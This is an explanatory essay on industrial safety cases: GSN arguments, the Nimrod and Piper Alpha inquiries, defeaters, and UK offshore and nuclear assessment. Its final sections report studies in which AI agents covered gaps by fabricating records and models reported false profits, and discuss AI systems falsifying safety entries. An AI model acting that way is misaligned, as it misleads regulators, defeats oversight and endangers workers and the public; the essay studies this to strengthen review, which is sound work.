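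A safety case supports large claims with smaller ones. In one of the manual's examples, the claim that aircrew are competent rests on three others: they are qualified, they have flown recently enough, and somebody periodically assesses them. Logbooks are evidence of recent flying only if supervisors check them, so the case also needs evidence that they do so each month. Similarly, a written procedure for testing the tank's trip is not evidence that anyone tests it.

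Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, represents such an argument as a tree. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles, and evidence goes in circles at the bottom. Strategies, which explain how a claim divides into smaller ones, go in parallelograms, and context, such as definitions, goes in rounded boxes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the usual procedure and applies it to an insulin pump. The safety-case writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, explains its basis, and writes the smaller claims that follow. The writer repeats these steps until every claim at the bottom has direct evidence.

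For the tank, one branch of the tree might look like this.

| Element | Wording | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The tank is acceptably safe to fill from the pipeline | |
| Context | "Acceptably safe" means at most 0.00001 fires or explosions a year from each cause of overfilling | Main claim |
| Context | "Fill" means a routine delivery at up to 550 cubic metres an hour | Main claim |
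| Strategy | Deal separately with each cause of overfilling in the hazard log | Main claim |
| Claim A | A delivery too large for the tank is acceptably unlikely to cause a fire or explosion | Strategy |
| Claim B | The operator will stop the flow when the alarm sounds | Claim A |
| Claim C | The trip will close the inlet valve if the operator does not stop the flow | Claim A |
| Claim D | The alarm and the trip share no parts | Claim A |
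| Evidence | Records of alarm drills | Claim B |
| Evidence | The trip's latest test certificate | Claim C |
| Evidence | The piping and instrumentation diagram | Claim D |

The layout makes some weaknesses easy to see. The only evidence for Claim D is a drawing, which would not show whether the alarm and trip cables share a duct. A reader of a 300-page report might never notice that the claim depended on that drawing.

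### Misleading without a false sentence

Every entry in the table could be true while the tank remained dangerous. "Fill" means a delivery at up to 550 cubic metres an hour, so a night when the pipeline delivers 900 falls outside the case. A reader who remembers the main claim but forgets this definition will believe that the case covers every delivery. Honest authors also have to limit their claims, so a limit is no sign of deceit. For example, the main claim about Hawkins's insulin pump covers only "routine use", which a separate treatment guide defines. A reviewer can still ask what keeps the plant within the limit. If nothing stops the pipeline company from raising the flow, the case does little to show that the real tank is safe.

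The strategy covers only the causes in the hazard log, a list of known hazards and what the company has done about them. Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind GSN, warned in 2008 about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the log. The Military Aviation Authority includes this among its "traps", because the real position is often less straightforward and the claim discourages readers from looking further. The claim is still true if the HAZOP missed the rise in flow, because it covers only identified hazards. Readers would also have to open the log to find out if the entry for the stuck gauge reads "accepted pending further work".

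Authors can also choose the evidence after the conclusion. Kelly described the "apologetic" safety case, in which the design is finished, a redesign would cost too much, and the author builds the best argument that the available evidence allows. Suppose the trip has failed two of its last ten annual tests but passed the latest one. An author who attaches only the latest certificate has stated nothing false. A trip that fails one test in five would still pass any given test 80% of the time, while a trip that fails one in a hundred would pass 99% of the time. A single pass is only about 1.2 times as likely from the more reliable trip, which hardly helps a reader tell the two apart, so the reviewer should ask for all ten results.

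Length can hide a problem too, even when every added page is accurate. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend 12 minutes on each page of a 200-page case, but only 72 seconds on each page of a 2,000-page one. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes military safety cases that consultants had padded to justify their invoices and that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

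### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave, now a judge, knew these documents from leading the inquiry into the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage the crew could not get to. The Defence Secretary asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to lead the inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

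Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review traced the fire to design flaws that BAE's predecessor companies had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so BAE was examining its own predecessors' work. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

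The fuel most likely came from an overflow through a valve that worked as designed, so possibly nothing on the aircraft was broken. A safety case is meant to find this sort of danger, but the Military Aviation Authority's account of the errors in this one shows that it did not describe the real aircraft accurately.

| What the safety case contained | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
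| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
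| Nothing about fuel from the overflow valve reaching the duct | Fuel had come out of this valve before, and was known to run back along the fuselage and re-enter it |

If the safety case's leak rate covered all the couplings on an aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. Anyone who compared that rate with the maintenance records could have seen that it was wrong. A member of the aircrew could have corrected the entry about the duct, but hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed.

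The review did not find that anyone had planted these errors, but it did find that BAE had deliberately kept from its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had offered only a vague recommendation of further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete and ready for them to sign off. Haddon-Cave later recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

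The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes the review's findings on individuals. BAE's chief airworthiness engineer hoped the project would improve his own standing and bring the company new business. He was prepared to "draw a veil over the incomplete nature of the work" and assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because of its record. Another BAE manager was prepared to see the customer get "a deliberately misleading impression" of how complete the work was.

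QinetiQ should have caught this. It never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting, and asked no intelligent questions there. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The open hazards were in those reports, so QinetiQ didn't have to see through a clever deception to find them. QinetiQ was independent in that it was a separate company, but the review called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

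The Ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior official with little supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. When it later worked through the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable", which the review said it plainly was not. The official also realised that he had overlooked some matters and, in the review's words, effectively covered over his mistakes, so there was concealment on the customer's side too.

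BAE at first said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report. In a fuller response in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly.

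### How good a precedent Nimrod is

Nimrod is probably the nearest documented case of an adversarial analyst in this field. BAE, an expert analyst with a commercial interest, presented its analysis as finished and deliberately hid from the people whose job was to check it that some hazards were still unresolved. The hazard that probably killed the crew was among them.

Those involved in the Nimrod safety case were deceptive about how complete the analysis was, but only biased about the risk. They believed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they regarded the safety case as paperwork. An analyst who knows that a safety trip is disconnected and writes that it works would be doing something worse, because that would hide a known danger, and the Nimrod review documents nothing of that kind.

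We can also learn little from the case about how well checks work against a skilled deceiver, because hardly anyone carried them out. Counting the open entries in BAE's reports would have been enough to find the problem. A deceiving analyst would have marked H73 "Closed" with a plausible reason, and a reader would then have had to test that reason against the aircraft.

If BAE had been honest at the handover, XV230 might still have been lost. The Ministry's team eventually considered H73 and judged the risk tolerable. BAE's silence made a careful second look less likely, but the team that would have taken it also assumed the aircraft was safe.

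### Whether the format invites bias

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that the safety case itself is part of the problem. As Hawkins summarises her criticism, an author who starts from the claim that a system is safe will look for evidence to support it and tend to ignore the rest. This confirmation bias gets worse when the author writes the case after the design is finished, because by then everyone needs it to conclude that the system is safe.

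The Nimrod case supports her argument. *The Nimrod Review* called the work an "archaeological" exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a former HSE specialist, explains that the task was to find old design documents that would demonstrate the aircraft's safety, and that nobody was looking for gaps. The format creates a further difficulty for a reviewer who has to allow for deceit. It requires only supporting evidence, so an author can leave out contrary evidence and still meet every requirement, and the reviewer can't tell from the result whether the omission was deliberate or due to bias.

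Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that safety cases are written only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, consisting mostly of literature reviews, interviews and detailed anecdotes. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, which makes the concession more persuasive. Their main defence is that few safety activities have better evidence behind them, so it is more useful to ask whether, and in which circumstances, safety cases work better than the alternatives. That is fair, but it does not answer Leveson's point about bias.

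Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but changing its purpose. He proposed calling the document a "risk case", because it should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety". He also wanted it to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. York researchers had advised him that an author should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should point out where it still needs work.

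A new name might prompt an honest author to think differently, but it would not deter a dishonest one. Shorter cases and operator involvement would help more, because a deceiver has less room to bury an open hazard in 20 pages than in 2,000, and aircrew have an obvious personal interest in the truth. Haddon-Cave also recommended that the armed services and their regulator write these cases themselves instead of paying industry. This would remove the contractor's commercial motive, although the contractor would still supply much of the design information. The services would also be judging their own aircraft, which is a concern given the Ministry's record on H73.

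Hawkins thinks the process of writing a safety case needs to change more than the notation does. In his method, the author checks each level of the tree for reasons the new claims might be false before adding the next level. The main argument contains only claims about the chain of events that leads to the hazard, and supporting material such as staff qualifications is kept separate. For the tank, claims about the alarm and the trip would stay in the main tree and the consultant's training certificates would go elsewhere, which makes padding easier to spot. He demonstrates the method on a single simple example, so its effect on real cases is unknown.

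### Defeaters

In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", who raises the objection that nobody wants to hear. Defeaters give that person a method for raising objections. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in a safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

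Hawkins distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the trip's failure to close the valve last week. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the evidence and the claim. If the test certificate belongs to a different tank, for example, the trip may still work perfectly, but the certificate is no evidence that it does. Undercutting defeaters matter most when an author may be misleading readers with true statements, because the evidence can be genuine and still fail to support the claim.

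Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework makes the search for defeaters a regular part of building and reviewing a case. Someone has to raise doubts about each step and then either answer them, change the system or the argument, or record them as remaining doubts. Each doubt needs a stated reason and assumptions so that others can evaluate it.

Claim C is that the trip will close the inlet valve. The evidence is the latest test certificate, and a possible defeater is that the test leaves the trip disabled. The technician moves a test lever to imitate a high level, watches the valve close and signs the certificate. If the lever then stays in the wrong position, the trip does not work even though the certificate is accurate. The switch without a padlock at Buncefield failed in much the same way.

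This doubt affects the whole argument, because Claim A fails without the trip. Someone other than the technician can resolve it for today by looking at the lever. To keep it resolved, the company could have a second person check the lever after every test, or fit a lever that springs back by itself. An author who wants to avoid the question could write "Resolved: the procedure requires the technician to return the lever". That may well be true, but it shows only what the technician is supposed to do, so the reviewer should reject this answer.

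Gohar and colleagues found that people record defeaters inconsistently, and that the lack of transparency lets people "game the audits" and project false confidence. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record, based on 46 papers and their own experience, and turned them into a one-page card. The card covers what the doubt is, when it arose, who raised it, why it matters, which part of the system it affects and how the team dealt with it. The card for the lever would include the name of the instrument engineer who raised the doubt, an explanation that the certificate could be accurate even if the trip did not work, and any rejected answers alongside the final one.

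The rejected answers may be the most useful part in an adversarial setting. If the author claimed that the procedure was enough and withdrew the claim only after an engineer objected, a later reviewer should see that exchange. Recording who raised each doubt also shows whether all the doubts came from the author. The only two case studies so far show that people can fill in the cards, but not that the cards expose more errors. Someone also has to stop the author from editing the cards afterwards.

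Language models can also suggest defeaters. Gohar and colleagues cite methods in which a model proposes doubts and people judge them, and note that work on defeaters has concentrated on the first version of a case, with little attention to later audits and maintenance. A model's mistakes are less dangerous here than in a HAZOP worksheet. A nonsensical doubt wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, whereas an invented safeguard in a worksheet could persuade the engineer that the tank is protected. The doubts that the model fails to raise are a bigger problem. If it also wrote the safety case, it may overlook the same things again or have the same reason to avoid them. The reviewer should use a different model, preferably from another supplier, and give it the argument and evidence without the author's own list of doubts.

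### Confidence as a number

After considering the doubts about a safety case, a reviewer may want to express the remaining confidence as a score. A regulator might use such scores to compare a case that deserves 92% confidence with one that deserves 78%. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 proposals for calculating these scores. Five used Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities along a diagram of linked claims. Six used related theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used a weighted average.

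Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, reviewed 12 proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in a safety case's argument. Most proposers had offered only a worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway showed that nine of the 12 techniques could give implausible results on similar examples. They concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They acknowledge that one counterexample does not prove that a technique is usually wrong, but the burden of proof lies with the people who propose it.

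If a safety case is scored by averaging the scores of its claims, a dishonest author could raise the result by adding minor claims. Suppose the tank's case has five claims. A reviewer gives four of them 0.95 and gives the claim about the trip 0.1, because nobody can find the trip's test records. The average is 0.78. The author then adds ten claims that are true and easy to support, such as that the tank has a painted number and that the operators have received the manual. If each gets 0.95, the average rises to 0.89, although the trip is no more trustworthy than before. More careful formulas can avoid this flaw, but with any single score, the reader may be tempted to stop before reaching the claim that got 0.1.

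### When the analyst also supplies the doubts

An author who wants to look rigorous can attach a list of 30 defeaters and answer each one convincingly. If the list leaves out the test lever, it will probably make the case more persuasive without improving safety. The author has moved the omission from the list of hazards to the list of doubts, where it is just as hard to notice.

Reviewers can protect themselves by listing ways the claims could be false before they read the author's list. They need not cover the whole tree. They can take the claims that matter most to the result and look for the easiest way each could be false. For the trip, "somebody left it switched off" is near the top of any such list. A technician from another depot might think of it sooner than an expert in safety arguments.

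The author's list still has some value because it puts answers on record. A reviewer can make it more useful by sending every author the same questions, such as "Can any test or repair leave this barrier disabled?" An author can omit a doubt without stating anything that can be disproved, but answering "no" is a definite statement that someone could disprove by visiting the tank. It might also be a criminal offence if the author knew it was false.

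This would have helped with Nimrod. At the handover, someone from QinetiQ or the Ministry could have asked how many hazards were still open and whether any of them could destroy the aircraft. BAE's managers would then have had to admit that 40% were open or tell a direct lie that their own reports would disprove.

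## The regulator's assessment after the Cullen inquiry

After Piper Alpha, the deadliest accident in the history of offshore oil, Britain introduced a rule that an offshore oil platform may not operate in its waters until a regulator has accepted its safety case. An author who wants to mislead therefore has to convince readers who did not commission the document and do not profit from the platform. The Nimrod safety case, by contrast, needed approval only from people involved in producing it.

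### What the operator of Piper Alpha knew

Piper Alpha was a large North Sea production platform run by the oil company Occidental. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Light hydrocarbons leaked, probably from the plate covering the opening, and exploded. The fire then burst the gas pipelines that connected the platform to its neighbours. The firewater pumps did not start automatically, because staff had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water. The disaster killed 167 people.

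Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. He found that Occidental had received warnings, including a report that its gas pipelines would take hours to empty and that a high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. Managers thought such a fire very unlikely but had no calculation to support that view. Cullen considered it dangerously superficial to rely on a qualitative opinion about so large a hazard. After a worker died in an accident on the platform in 1987, Occidental pleaded guilty to offences involving work permits and shift handovers. Managers still took the absence of complaints about the permit system as a sign that it worked.

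Occidental's managers resemble the biased analyst more than the deceiving one. They knew about the hazard and persuaded themselves that it would not matter. They had no safety case to falsify, because the rules that made onshore companies report on their major hazards did not apply offshore. Cullen therefore designed his reforms mainly for companies that had not thought hard enough, which affects how well the reforms work against a careful company that wants to mislead.

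### How much honesty the reforms assume

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, including one that every installation should have a safety case. Barrell (1992), who headed the Health and Safety Executive's new Offshore Safety Division, writes in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the safety case is primarily a way for the operator to understand its own risks, and only secondarily an aid to surveillance. That purpose assumes the operator is honest. Writing a safety case might have forced Occidental to estimate the likelihood of the gas fire, but a company that already knows the likelihood and dislikes it can choose how to describe it. The requirement still has some value against such a company, because it produces dated, specific claims that someone can later compare with the platform.

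Cullen also recommended that a single regulator should accept or refuse each safety case. The Department of Energy had overseen most offshore safety, while also encouraging oil production, until HSE took over in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later HSE had 226, including 108 inspectors, and was aiming for about 400. This transfer protects against a regulator that is reluctant to find problems, but not against a duty holder that lies.

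Barrell points out that the onshore reports of the time only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. Because an offshore case also needs HSE's formal acceptance, HSE can refuse it for a poor argument without proving that the platform is dangerous. This power does not depend on the duty holder's honesty, but most of the facts in the argument still come from the duty holder, so it helps only with falsehoods that an assessor can notice.

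Replacing detailed rules with goals is the reform that assumes the most honesty from duty holders. If a rule requires a certain valve, an inspector can check for it. The main goal, however, is to reduce risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable, so a duty holder may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The duty holder usually estimates that risk.

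HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* (2006) gives figures that show how sensitive this test is. HSE valued a life at £1 million, and the offshore industry typically multiplied this by six, which HSE regarded as the minimum, to decide when a cost became grossly disproportionate. With a threshold of £6 million per life, a company must build a £3 million fire wall that would save one life over the platform's lifetime. If an analyst understates the risk threefold, the wall appears to save only a third of a life, at a cost of £9 million per life, and the company can leave it out. As with LOPA, honest analysts often differ by more than a factor of three.

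Detailed rules can also fail, because a company can obey all of them and still have a hazard that the rule-makers never considered. HSE's principles keep some of the benefit of rules. Duty holders must normally match recognised good practice, whatever their own calculations suggest. They must also give a detailed explanation if they use a risk calculation to reject a measure that engineering judgement favours. A dishonest analyst would probably find the good-practice requirement harder to evade, because other people wrote the codes and an assessor can read them without the analyst's help.

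### From submission to acceptance

HSE wrote the 2006 edition of its principles for regulations made in 2005. Those regulations now cover only internal waters, such as estuaries. In other British waters, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* apply. They keep the rule that an installation may not operate without an accepted safety case, and they require the duty holder to review the case thoroughly at least every five years. A petrol depot comes under separate onshore regulations, also from 2015. Its operator must submit a safety report, which the regulator must examine. The regulator can prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient, but it does not formally accept the report.

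An offshore safety case describes the installation, its surroundings and the work done there. It must also demonstrate that the management system is adequate, that there are proper arrangements for audit, and that the duty holder has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and controlled them. The duty holder may cite supporting material, but the case itself must contain every essential part of the argument. This makes it harder to claim that all hazards are under control while recording unresolved ones in a separate log that isn't attached.

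Assessors look for a systematic hazard identification process that covers all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards and the events that could start them. The duty holder should explain why its method, such as a HAZOP, suits the installation. It should also consider sequences of failures, such as a gas release followed by a failure to isolate the leak, and activities that happen at the same time, such as well maintenance during production. HSE also expects the process to include consulting the workforce.

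Most of these questions concern how the team worked. A dishonest team can use a suitable method, consult the workforce and still leave out a hazard. To notice the omission, assessors need something to compare the safety case with. They have an advantage over most reviewers because they also read the cases of competing companies. If the cases for 30 similar platforms cover ships colliding with the legs and another does not, assessors can spot the omission. This comparison will not reveal a missing hazard that is peculiar to one platform.

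Under HSE's principles, companies may leave minor risks out of detailed study if they explain their criteria, but HSE warns them not to divide a risk until each piece looks trivial. Dividing a risk this way lets an analyst hide it without making a false statement. Suppose gas leaks from a pipe system would kill someone once in 1,000 years, and the company ignores anything rarer than once in 10,000. If the analyst divides the system into 20 equal sections, each has a fatal leak once in 20,000 years, so all 20 drop out of the study. The assessor can catch this by adding up the risks the company has excluded.

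When assessors have doubts, they usually discuss them informally with the duty holder first. If that does not settle the matter, they send an Issue Note. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes four levels of Issue Note and counts those at the top two.

| Level | Meaning | Sent by 31 March 1995 | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HSE cannot accept the case until the duty holder resolves the issue | 13 | 12 |
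| 2 | The issue may prevent acceptance | 575 | 533 |
| 3 | HSE is making an enquiry, such as a request for information | No figure | No figure |
| 4 | HSE is confirming progress | No figure | No figure |

The case manager then recommends a decision to senior managers, who notify the duty holder and the workforce's representatives. HSE always gives the duty holder a chance to resolve the problem before rejecting a case. A duty holder that disagrees with a rejection can ask HSE's governing body to review it.

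This is a fair way to treat an honest company that has explained something badly. It also helps a dishonest one, which learns from each note which passage failed to convince the assessor and can then try again. An assessor can reduce this advantage by keeping the first answer and asking why it changed. If a company first wrote that the firewater pumps start in 30 seconds and, after a query, that they start in 90, the second figure may be an honest correction, but the assessor should ask where the first one came from. Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), makes such changes easy to find by asking companies that resubmit a safety case to send one clean copy and another that shows every change (*Making submissions to NOPSEMA*, 2026).

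### What assessment had achieved by 1995

HSE received 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1993. By 31 March 1995 it had completed 92 of a planned 118 assessments and accepted 89 cases. The difference of three was due to the administration of formal acceptance, which two cases did not legally need. HSE had not refused any case, but not every installation passed. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case after failing to show that the risks were tolerable, and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

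The timetable also put pressure on the regulator. From December 1995, any installation without an accepted case would have to stop work. HSE had eight months to finish the remaining 124 assessments, more than it had completed in the previous 16 months, and it used the number of acceptances as a principal measure of progress. Under these conditions, even an honest assessor with a queue of cases has a reason to accept a doubtful answer to a Level 2 note, and a duty holder that wants to mislead would benefit from submitting a long case late.

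HSE looked more closely at the notes for a limited number of cases. About 45% of these notes concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% management systems. About 10% led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45% led to clarification of the argument, and duty holders closed the remaining 45% by sending supplementary information. If those proportions held for all 545 resolved notes, about 55 brought a tangible improvement.

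Some of the improvements were substantial. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after assessors raised the possibility of a catastrophic mooring failure. The owner of a drilling rig had to redo much of its hazard identification and risk calculation because HSE found fundamental flaws. The major changes that HSE lists cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. A few changes like these could justify a large number of notes that achieved nothing, and some notes, such as a request for a missing drawing, only needed a document in reply. Still, about nine in ten notes led to changes in the duty holder's documents but changed little about the installation or its management.

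HSE also tried to measure how far the new regime had reduced risk. It added up the expected annual deaths on 13 installations before and after the planned safety work, and found a fall from 4 to 1.19, or about 70%. The figures came from calculations and judgements by the operators' staff and contractors. HSE acknowledged the uncertainty but expected many of the errors to cancel out when the two totals were compared. Honest errors might well cancel, because a wrong leak rate would affect both figures. But an analyst who wanted the planned work to look sufficient could deliberately lower only the second figure, and that error would not cancel.

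Seven of the 13 installations started with a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year, which the offshore industry has typically treated as the maximum tolerable. Six of those seven finished below it. Real engineering work may fully explain this, since older platforms had well-known shortcomings and three of these platforms accounted for 82% of the fall in expected deaths. But the operators knew where the limit was, so their figures alone are not good evidence that the platforms met it.

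### When supplementary text is almost free

In 1995, answering an Issue Note took an engineer's time. If an assessor asked how the operator knew that the firewater pumps would start after a power failure, the operator could answer in an afternoon if it had already studied the question. Otherwise it would need to do the work or invent a convincing account of it, which required someone who understood the pumps. A good answer was therefore some evidence that the operator had done the work.

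Suppose operators that had done the work gave a convincing answer 90% of the time, and the others did so 30% of the time. A convincing answer would then be three times as likely from an operator that had done the work. But a language model can write fluently about pump tests whether or not anyone has tested the pumps. If both kinds of operator used one and convinced the assessor 95% of the time, the answer would no longer help the assessor tell them apart. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to doubt that language models make a convincing answer weaker evidence that the work was done.

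Reading also remains slow. If duty holders had closed 45% of the 588 notes by submitting 50 pages for each, HSE would have received about 13,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one assessor would need 11 weeks to read what a language model could write in about a day.

HSE defended assessment by arguing that its main benefit may come before submission. A company that expects thorough questions has a reason to examine its platform carefully and replace the mooring lines before anyone asks, and no Issue Note will record that improvement. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as great as the direct one, but conceded that it was hard to quantify. An outside survey gives HSE's argument modest support. Nine of 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report.

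The defence is reasonable, so the 10% figure probably understates what assessment achieved. But the indirect effect depends on companies believing that assessors can tell good engineering from a good description of it. Language models make the description much easier to write, while mooring lines still cost about the same. If companies conclude that a fluent answer will close any note, their incentive to improve the platform in advance will weaken too, and HSE would have no figures to show this.

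Assessors can respond by asking for less prose. For the firewater pumps, they could request the start times that the control system recorded in the last ten tests, along with the name of a technician who was present and is willing to take a telephone call. A company or its AI system could still falsify the start times, but these would be specific false statements that someone can check. HSE could also record which notes a duty holder closed with text alone and give its inspectors that list to check on the platform. Now that text takes little effort to produce, companies can no longer object to the cost of paperwork when HSE asks for a complete record, such as every deviation that a HAZOP team considered and dismissed.

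### Audits and paper trails

Cullen's reforms also relied on audits. Barrell called the requirement to show adequate audit arrangements a unique feature of the new regulations. He expected auditors to be independent of line management and to question the company's standards as well as its compliance with them.

A decade later, Cullen led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. On 5 October 1999, a train passed a red signal near Paddington station in London and hit another train, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Railway companies had safety cases and audits, but the inquiry heard evidence that auditors checked paperwork instead of finding out whether what should have been happening was happening.

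An auditor who follows a paper trail can find missing forms, which are a useful clue in a badly run company. They would be much less useful if an AI system kept the records. A system that covered up gaps as readily as the agents Guo and colleagues tested could write minutes for a meeting that never happened and a closing note for a repair that nobody made, all with consistent dates. An auditor should therefore put little weight on a complete set of records if the system that keeps them also fills the gaps.

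*Safety cases* (2026), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), cites Cullen's view at Ladbroke Grove that a safety case regime ought to make people think hard about how to lower risks. A manager who signs a case that a model wrote overnight may have done very little of this thinking, even if every record in it is true. ONR expects duty holders to understand their case, its assumptions and its limits. An assessor can easily test this understanding by asking the manager to explain, without the document, what would happen if the main power supply failed. A manager who cannot answer has probably not checked the model's work either.

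### Who answers for a false safety case

The duty holder is responsible for the safety case whether an employee, a consultant or an AI system wrote it. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect their workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and if something goes wrong, the employer must prove that it did. A prosecutor does not have to show that the company intended harm or knew its safety case was false. A court can also convict a director who consented to the offence or whose neglect led to it.

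The threat of prosecution gives a duty holder good reason to distrust a convenient draft, but prosecution is uncertain. Nobody prosecuted Occidental over Piper Alpha, for example. Liability may also be a weak deterrent for the smaller firms that supply much of the information. After Buncefield, the judge fined the oil company Total £3.6 million, but fined the firms that made and installed the high-level switch only £1,000 each.

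The separate offence of giving false information applies to anyone who knowingly or recklessly writes a false entry. It works best as a deterrent for people who can be identified and who fear losing their career or going to prison. For example, a technician at Sellafield who considered copying a column of measurements could imagine having to explain it to a court.

Neither kind of law deters an AI system directly. A model owns nothing that a court could take, cannot go to prison, and is not a person who could commit the offence. Its supplier may also have withdrawn the model years before an accident exposes a false entry. A model might still refuse to falsify records because of how its developer trained it, but the duty holder needs evidence that the training worked.

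An operator could try to imitate deterrence by putting a threat in the model's instructions, but in an experiment by Lu and colleagues, the threat of dismissal did not stop models from reporting false profits. However, that threat penalised bad news rather than dishonesty, so it gave the models a reason to conceal losses. A threat to stop using any system that makes a false entry might work better, although it could lead the system to falsify only entries that are unlikely to be checked.

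Liability therefore has to work through the people around the model. A company that expects to pay for an accident has reason to test the model, compare its entries with the original records and demand a warranty from the supplier. But it also has a reason not to check the model's output, because without checks it is harder to prove that the company knew the output was false. The offence includes the word "recklessly" to cover people who avoid finding out. Recklessness would probably be easier to prove if the regulator had already told companies to check what their AI systems write.

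### What regulators expect when AI writes the case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has gone furthest in setting expectations for the use of AI in safety cases. Its guide, issued in June 2026, tells inspectors to expect a safety case to be transparent about where and how AI was used, whether for safety analysis, drafting text or compiling arguments. The duty holder should also oversee the material well enough to be sure it is fit for purpose. ONR calls these initial expectations, pending a revision of its broader assessment principles. In a consultation document that July, ONR (2026) said it planned to publish the revised principles by the end of the year and disclosed that it had used AI, with human oversight, to help draft them.

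Disclosure of model use lets an assessor direct checks to the right place. If a model filled in the safeguards column, the assessor can begin with entries whose source documents are missing. But this depends on the duty holder being honest and knowing where models were used. A consultant may have used a model without telling the client, and a valve manufacturer may have used one to summarise its test results. ONR's expectation would be more useful if duty holders had to ask their suppliers whether they used a model, name the model and version, and keep the drafts.

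ONR has also looked at AI in the plant itself. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on its project with other regulators and nuclear companies, which studied two systems for interpreting images. ONR concluded that Britain's goal-setting framework was suitable for AI, though it did not present this as a formal regulatory position. The conclusion does not easily apply to AI-written safety cases. Developers can measure an image system's errors against pictures that people have labelled, but nobody has a complete list of the hazards on a new platform to check a safety case against.

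HSE does not seem to have published specific requirements for AI-written safety cases. It says that it regulates AI wherever its use affects health and safety in the workplaces it covers, under laws that mostly set goals rather than methods. On that basis, a safety case written by a model has to meet the same standard as any other. HSE is still gathering evidence. It says its AI work includes research on the safe use of AI in process safety, with support from the AI Security Institute, and in March it used its *Health and safety updates* (2026) to invite engineers to complete an anonymous survey about how they use AI in safety-related work.

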